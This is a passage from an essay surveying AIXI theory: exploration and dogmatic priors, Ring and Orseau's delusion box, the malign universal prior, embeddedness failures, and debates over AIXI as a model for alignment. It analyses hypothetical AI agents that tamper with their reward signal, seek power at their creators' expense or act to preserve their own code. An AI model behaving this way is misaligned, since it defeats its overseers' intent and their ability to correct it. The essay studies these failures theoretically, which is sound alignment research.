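Thompson sampling can be wasteful even where nothing is dangerous. Leike describes a row of slot machines in which one always pays slightly less than 1, one of the n others pays 1, and the rest pay nothing. A Bayesian agent keeps playing the first machine if its payment is close enough to 1. A Thompson sampler always plays the machine that pays 1 in the environment it has drawn, so it tries about n/2 machines before it finds the one that actually pays 1. With n = 100 and a first machine that pays 0.999, the Bayesian agent loses about 0.1 over 100 steps and the Thompson sampler about 50. BayesExp can waste even more, because it also seeks information that is irrelevant to reward.

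### When mistakes can be undone

Thompson sampling also has sublinear regret if the environment is recoverable, a property defined by comparing two agents. One follows the optimal policy from the start, and the other follows the worst possible policy until time t and then switches to the optimal one. The environment is recoverable if the difference between their expected values from t onwards goes to zero as t increases.

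This depends on discounting as well as on the environment. If repairing a mistake takes 1,000 steps without reward, an agent that looks 100 steps ahead loses nearly all the reward it considers, while an agent that looks a million steps ahead loses very little. Ordinary geometric discounting, in which each step counts a fixed percentage less than the one before, keeps the horizon constant, so mistakes would have to become quicker to repair as time went on. Leike suggests weights proportional to e^(−√t)/√t, which make the horizon grow, though more slowly than time.

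The theorem requires the discount weights to be positive and decreasing, with a horizon that grows more slowly than time. Under these conditions, every policy that is asymptotically optimal in mean has sublinear regret in a recoverable environment, so its average loss per step goes to zero. Sublinear regret does not imply asymptotic optimality in mean. An agent that plays a worthless slot machine only at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on makes 11 mistakes in its first 1,024 steps, but under geometric discounting its value falls short of the optimal value by at least a fixed amount at each of them.

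Bayesian agents need no extra exploration if they predict sequences with a one-step horizon, or if their mixture contains only ergodic Markov decision processes and their horizon grows without bound. Exploring an ergodic process to a given accuracy takes a fixed number of steps, which become a negligible fraction of the horizon as it grows. If the horizon is bounded, a dogmatic prior can keep the agent following a bad policy even when its mixture contains only these processes.

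### The cost of exploration

Exploring is low-risk in many video games because a player who loses can start again, but a robot that drives off a cliff may not get another chance. Asymptotic optimality gives an agent no reason to avoid such traps, because once it is in one, all its actions are equally bad and therefore all optimal. It may even require the agent to enter them, since any trap could contain a hidden reward. Leike and Hutter had already objected in 2015 that BayesExp must take actions that it expects to be extremely harmful or dangerous.

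Leike accepted that the standard was unsatisfactory. Performance over any finite period doesn't count, so an agent can do nothing useful for a million years and still meet the standard, even though discounting is supposed to make early rewards matter most. He would have preferred guarantees for finite times, but these are impossible without further assumptions about the environment. He left open what a good standard would be.

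Readers of the LessWrong forum had argued about exploration in 2015, soon after the original result. One commenter wanted AI development to begin with a pure learning phase, in which an operator overrides the agent and makes it try different actions until its experience contradicts the threat of hell. Another hoped to find a minimum rate of exploration that would work for most priors.

A critic replied that no learning phase could test everything. An agent's prior might favour a world just like ours except that wonderful things happen if the sun blows up, and no operator would let the agent check. The critic also objected to a fixed exploration rate. Two theories of physics might fit all the data, and the only experiment to distinguish them might destroy the universe if one of them is true. Whether to run it depends on how probable that theory is, which depends on the prior. The critic thought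 that an agent with a good prior would explore sensibly without being forced to, and that forced exploration would not be enough to save an agent with a bad prior. The advocate of a learning phase answered that even an agent with the right prior would have limited computing power, and so could start only with an approximation of that prior.

Leike's results give the learning phase some support, since they show that a Bayesian agent can learn to act optimally if another policy has explored enough for it. But the right time to stop exploring depends on how close the agent's estimates are to the truth, which the agent cannot check without already knowing the environment. In recoverable environments, stopping late does little lasting harm, so the case for forced exploration is strong. Where mistakes are permanent, the critic has the better argument, but the better prior the critic asks for requires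 solving the open problem of how to choose one.

### The 2024 textbook

In 2015 Leike and Hutter wrote that AIXI "may still serve as a gold standard for AI", although AIXI is relative to the choice of universal Turing machine. A year later Leike wanted to "dispel AIXI's status as the gold standard for reinforcement learning". He proposed treating AIXI as a description of strong AI that leaves out the details of learning and computation, rather than as a plan for building it.

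Hutter returned to the earlier phrase in the textbook *An Introduction to Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Hutter, Quarel and Catt, 2024), which calls AIXI "the theoretical gold standard for intelligent behavior". The book has chapters on the optimality of universal agents, alternatives to AIXI and the safety of artificial general intelligence, and several on practical approximations.

The book's abstract describes AIXI as an optimal agent that learns to act optimally in unknown environments, and does not mention the choice of UTM. AIXI is optimal in the sense that no agent has a higher expected reward under AIXI's own prior. The claim about learning is true for some restricted classes of environments, but for the class of all computable environments it conflicts with Orseau's theorem, whatever the UTM.

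## The debate over AIXI as a model for AI alignment

AI alignment is the problem of making AI systems do what their designers intend. Alignment researchers often argue about machines far more capable than any that exist, and these arguments are hard to check because nobody can define those machines exactly. AIXI has a complete definition, and Hutter said in the talk *Principled discussion of ASI safety by Marcus Hutter* that mathematicians can prove things about it, "including safety properties".

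Some researchers use AIXI as a warning, and others as a starting point for a safer design. *Asymptotically unambitious artificial general intelligence* rejects AIXI itself, arguing that it would eventually hijack its reward, but borrows its main ideas for an algorithm that people could direct to any task. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) claims more broadly that AIXI would arguably seek power at its creators' expense, whatever rewards they gave it. *From AGI to ASI* uses AIXI as the upper end of a continuous scale of intelligence, which systems can in principle keep climbing with more computing power, more data and the right algorithms.

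Such claims treat AIXI as a single agent, but Leike and Hutter's result means that it is a family of agents, one for each universal prior, which can behave in completely different ways.

### The delusion box

The claim about reward hijacking goes back to 2011, when Ring and Orseau imagined a "delusion box" in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*. The box sits between the world and the agent's senses and can change any observation. At each step, the agent acts on the world and also sends the box a program, which may leave observations alone or replace every reward with 1.

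Let p be the probability, according to the agent, that its environment contains such a box, and let r be the average reward it expects there if it leaves the box alone. Using the box is worth at least p, since it yields 1 if the box exists and at least 0 otherwise. Leaving it alone is worth at most pr + (1 − p), since the agent cannot get more than 1 even if there is no box. The agent will therefore use the box once

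p > 1/(2 − r)

If honest work earns 0.5 per step, the threshold is about 0.67. If it earns 0.9, the threshold is about 0.91.

Ring and Orseau called their results "statements" and "arguments" rather than theorems. In a footnote, they assume that the agent has already explored its environment and that p is "as high as needed".

They applied the same test to three other agents. An agent that values correct predictions would program the box to show it something predictable, and an agent with a fixed goal would show itself the observations that count as success. Only an agent that values knowledge would mostly leave the box alone, because observations it makes up teach it nothing about the world. In a second scenario, the environment can also rewrite the agent's code. At least in the simple case they analysed, a reward maximiser with a delusion box then behaves like an agent whose only aim is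 to survive, because it can give itself full reward as long as its code is intact.

Later accounts tend to leave out the condition on p. Hibbard (2013) wrote in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* that Ring and Orseau had shown that reinforcement learning agents will choose to "wirehead". The word comes from a 1954 experiment in which a rat could press a bar to send current into the reward centre of its brain. *Asymptotically unambitious artificial general intelligence* also cites the result without a condition. According to the LessWrong reference page *Delusion Box*, Eliezer Yudkowsky had argued earlier that AIXI would find ways to control its reward channel.

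### What the dogmatic prior does to the argument

AIXI can be given a dogmatic prior for any computable policy that does useful work, never tampers with its observations and has an expected reward that always stays above 0.01. With this prior, AIXI is about 99 per cent sure that tampering would lead to zero reward forever. It therefore gives a probability below 1 per cent to the delusion box working, while Ring and Orseau's argument requires at least 50 per cent. Their argument is still valid, but it doesn't apply to this AIXI because its condition is never met.

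A dogmatic prior can equally be built for a policy that keeps trying to tamper. AIXI would then keep trying, even in a world where tampering achieves nothing, as long as it expected enough reward.

Leike and Hutter also proved a more general version for agents with a finite lifetime. For every policy, there is a universal prior under which AIXI follows only that policy until its lifetime ends. A claim about such an agent's behavior therefore holds for all universal priors only if it holds for every policy. The claims that AIXI will seize its reward signal, leave it alone, or seek power do not hold for every policy, so each needs a condition on the prior, like the one in Ring and Orseau's footnote.

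The dogmatic prior is not a safety device, because designers who wanted to use it as one would have to write down a complete policy that was both safe and useful, and they could run that policy instead.

### Whether ordinary priors behave better

Cole Wyeth, a doctoral student of Hutter and Ming Li, argues in *Responses to all criticisms of AIXI* that nobody would choose such a prior, and he calls the machines behind the 2015 result "aggressively bad" choices. It is plausible that an AIXI with an ordinary prior would tamper with its reward. If it had seen enough physics and engineering, it would presumably conclude that its reward arrives through a wire it could reach.

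But nobody appears to have proved this, or any general theorem that ordinary priors make AIXI behave better than contrived ones. Such a theorem would need a definition of "ordinary", which the search for a natural machine has not produced. It would also have to account for Orseau's proof that AIXI eventually stops exploring under every universal prior, perhaps before it learns about the wire. Wyeth lists the problem as unsolved in *Open problems in AIXI agent foundations*, asking whether some UTMs are better than others for agents, or whether a good "curriculum" of early experience could make up for the difference. More precisely, he asks when a short sequence of observations can bring the beliefs of agents with different UTMs close together. He guesses that a reward-maximising AIXI "probably wireheads", after first eliminating any serious threats.

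In *Responses to all criticisms of AIXI*, Wyeth defends the theory without such a theorem. He finds it unsurprising that a UTM encodes some knowledge, and reasonable that AIXI refuses to explore when it judges exploration too risky. He argues that people can still correct its mistakes by showing it a suitable history, instead of leaving it to discover the effects of its actions on its own. He thinks this is the best anyone can expect from a general agent, though he allows that some UTMs may be more natural than others.

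The last part of this defence resembles the learning phase that a LessWrong commenter had proposed in 2015. It works against the original dogmatic prior, but someone can build another that survives it. In this new prior, the hell environment ignores all deviations during the first million steps and punishes only later ones. During a shorter curriculum, it predicts exactly as well as the ordinary mixture does, so its share of the weight stays the same. A long enough curriculum would defeat this prior too, but no fixed length is enough for every prior.

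If a dogmatic AIXI wrongly believes that tampering with its reward signal would lower its reward, its operators would have to correct it by showing that tampering would raise it. A more accurate prior makes AIXI more capable, but not necessarily safer.

Even an ordinary universal prior may contain something like a hell environment that nobody designed. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano argued in 2016 that the universal prior is "malign". Some short programs simulate universes, and intelligent life might evolve in a few of them. Civilisations in those universes could run many simulations of worlds like ours and interfere just after important decisions. An agent that took this seriously might do what the simulators wanted for fear of what would happen otherwise.

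Wyeth at first dismissed the argument, then partly accepted it in *Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument*. A hypothesis about the agent's observations has to specify both the laws of physics and where in the universe the observations come from. The universal prior does not assume that they come from a thinking being rather than, say, the inside of a star, so pointing to one particular robot takes extra bits. Simulators would mostly copy worlds with decision makers in them, so the simulation hypothesis can leave out much of this information. But it also has to describe the simulators' own universe, and Wyeth could not tell which hypothesis would have the shorter description.

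The argument also requires that the simulators' universe be simple, that life evolve there quite early, and that the simulators have vast computing power and care about influencing other universes. The hypothesis also slowly loses weight as important moments pass without interference. Wyeth guesses that the prior "probably isn't malign 'in practice'", but neither he nor Christiano has proved anything.

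One commenter defended the prior by citing the bounds on its prediction errors. Another replied that these bounds limit the number of errors but not their timing, so a hypothesis could predict well for years and then fail at a critical moment. It could also make false predictions only about actions the agent is unlikely to take. Such predictions never get tested, as with the dogmatic prior. Wyeth now describes the malign prior as a needlessly complicated example of a bad prior that prevents exploration.

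### Wyeth's case for AIXI

The posts belong to a sequence, *AIXI Agent foundations*, in which Wyeth proposes the theory of AIXI as a "central paradigm" for agent foundations, the mathematical study of idealised agents. He argues that any Bayesian superintelligence must combine a rich prior with something to maximise, and so must resemble AIXI in structure. He admits that AIXI is not a perfect model, but compares it to the Riemann integral, which students learn before the more general Lebesgue integral. Mathematicians developed the Lebesgue integral without discarding the Riemann integral.

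Wyeth complains that the critics rarely prove anything. If AIXI fails as a model of superintelligence, a precise account of where it fails could explain what makes alignment hard. But most researchers in the field have built their own frameworks, and Wyeth thinks some of the last major progress on AIXI came from Leike's thesis. He originally called his replies to the critics "rebuttals", but later wrote that this was a drastic overstatement and that many of the criticisms are roughly correct but too informal.

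*The AIXI perspective on AI safety* also argues from current technology. After only its initial training, a large language model gives explicit probabilities for what comes next, like the predictive half of AIXI, while its internal workings remain mostly opaque. Wyeth thinks this is roughly the right level of access for safety researchers to assume. AIXI's hypotheses are programs, with no part labelled "human" or "human values" for a designer to point to. Even someone who could inspect all of them could not reliably work out what they mean, because no general procedure can determine what an arbitrary program does.

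The post does not discuss the choice of UTM directly, but in the comments Wyeth suggests that the 2015 result on bad priors could serve as a model of an alignment failure. AIXI has to learn how its rewards are produced, as it does everything else about its environment. If a false hypothesis about this has too much weight and discourages the exploration that would refute it, AIXI may pursue the wrong thing indefinitely. This looks much like goal misgeneralisation, in which an AI system learns a goal that fits its training but produces the wrong behaviour afterwards, though Wyeth says he is confused about how far the similarity goes.

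### An agent outside its world

An older objection, which applies whatever the prior, is that AIXI treats itself as separate from the world. It acts on the world and observes it, but assumes that nothing in the world can change how it thinks. A real AI system runs on a computer that is part of its world. Critics have suggested that a machine built on AIXI's principles might drop an anvil on its own computer to see what happens.

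A better UTM cannot completely solve this problem. Changing the UTM only moves weight between hypotheses that AIXI already considers. All of these are easier to compute than AIXI itself, so none of them describes a world that contains AIXI.

In practice, a good prior and some careful teaching might be enough. AIXI can represent something like death, since its hypotheses include programs that stop producing observations. Wyeth has also proposed a version of AIXI that works out which actions it would have chosen in the past and attributes any difference from what its body actually did to outside interference. Engineers could harmlessly tamper with its hardware and let it observe the results. It would then learn how physical events disturb its actions, and could predict that a falling anvil would disturb them permanently. The proposal assumes that the prior gives such explanations reasonable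 weight, and a dogmatic prior might not.

Nate Soares raised a different problem, in which AIXI has to bargain with someone who can read its code. AIXI has no concept of its code affecting the world except through its actions, so it could not deliberately run a particular program to reassure the other side. Wyeth replies that this situation hardly ever arises, and that a person would do no better if a doctor offered treatment only in return for a certain pattern on a brain scan. He also suggests giving a practical version of AIXI some control over its own computations, as people have over their attention.

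Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, proved theorems about part of the debate. They studied "joint AIXI", a variant that uses one universal distribution to predict its own actions as well as its observations and rewards. This is the most direct way to make AIXI treat itself as part of the world, and researchers had usually assumed without proof that it fails.

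Joint AIXI can fail in about the simplest environment possible, where the agent chooses 0 or 1 and receives the same bit as its reward. Ordinary AIXI always learns this, because the correct hypothesis never makes a mistake and so keeps at least its original weight. Joint AIXI also favours hypotheses that predict the agent's actions well, including ones that predict rewards badly. Wyeth and Hutter proved that for some sequences of actions, Joint AIXI never settles on the right prediction. Their theorem has no condition on the UTM, so choosing a better machine would not obviously help.

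Joint AIXI learns to predict every deterministic environment, whatever actions occur, if its probabilities for the next symbol are rescaled to add up to 1. Without rescaling, they can add up to less than 1 because some programs stop producing output. Nobody knows whether the result extends to environments that involve chance, and Wyeth and Hutter think this is unlikely.

Both theorems allow an adversary to choose the actions. The agent might never choose the damaging sequences itself, so joint AIXI may still behave well in ordinary environments. The theorems also do not cover the anvil problem or cases where the agent's code is exposed.

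Wyeth and Hutter assessed three more ambitious designs as well:

- **Reflective AIXI**, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, considers environments that can consult a special oracle. The oracle answers questions about programs that may consult it too, so the agent can reason about others as powerful as itself. Wyeth and Hutter think highly of this approach, partly because an algorithm can approximate it better and better over time. It still assumes unlimited computing power, so it is unclear what it implies about machines that improve themselves.
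- **Self-AIXI** is uncertain about its own policy as well as its environment, and plans only one step ahead. It needs an optimal policy to be among those it considers, which reflective oracles can ensure.
- **Space-time embedded intelligence** goes furthest. In its most extreme form, the agent is just some of the bits in the computation that produces its universe. Wyeth and Hutter doubt that a theory with so few assumptions can be useful.

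All of these designs still depend on the prior. Reflective AIXI, for example, is a Bayesian agent that can make irreversible mistakes, so Leike's extended version of the dogmatic prior should apply to it too.

### AIXI and systems trained as today's are

Other critics doubt that AIXI resembles the AI systems that companies build. One commenter on *The AIXI perspective on AI safety* objected that the theory leaves out "inner alignment", the problem of getting a trained system to adopt the goal it was trained for. AIXI maximises reward by definition. Training a neural network with rewards makes the rewarded behaviour more likely, but the network does not necessarily end up with reward, or anything else in particular, as its goal. The alignment researcher Alex Turner summed this up as "reward is not the optimization target". If he is right, we may learn little about trained networks from a proof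 that AIXI seizes its reward signal.

Wyeth answers that training now rewards success across a very wide range of tasks, and that future systems will probably keep learning from rewards while they work. He expects a network that generalises well enough to be dangerous to generalise "something like AIXI". He still worries that a system might stop pursuing reward once its training ends, or once it models itself as part of the physical world.

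His answer doesn't settle which version of AIXI such a network would resemble. A trained network's counterpart to a prior comes from its architecture, data and training, and nobody has shown that this counterpart amounts to a well-behaved universal prior.

A commenter on *Responses to all criticisms of AIXI* raised the related difficulty that, because AIXI is uncomputable, a theorem about it does not automatically hold for its approximations, and each one needs its own proof. Wyeth agreed that this was a good point. AIXItl, for example, can fail to act at all because it relies on proofs, a fault that AIXI lacks.

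Wyeth concedes that statements about AIXI will at best hold for real systems in the long run. He therefore hopes to transfer only guarantees that survive changes by a constant factor, which is why he thinks more about controlling AI systems than about giving them the right values. This requirement is hard to meet, because changing the UTM alters weights only by a constant factor but can turn an AIXI that tampers with its reward into one that never does.
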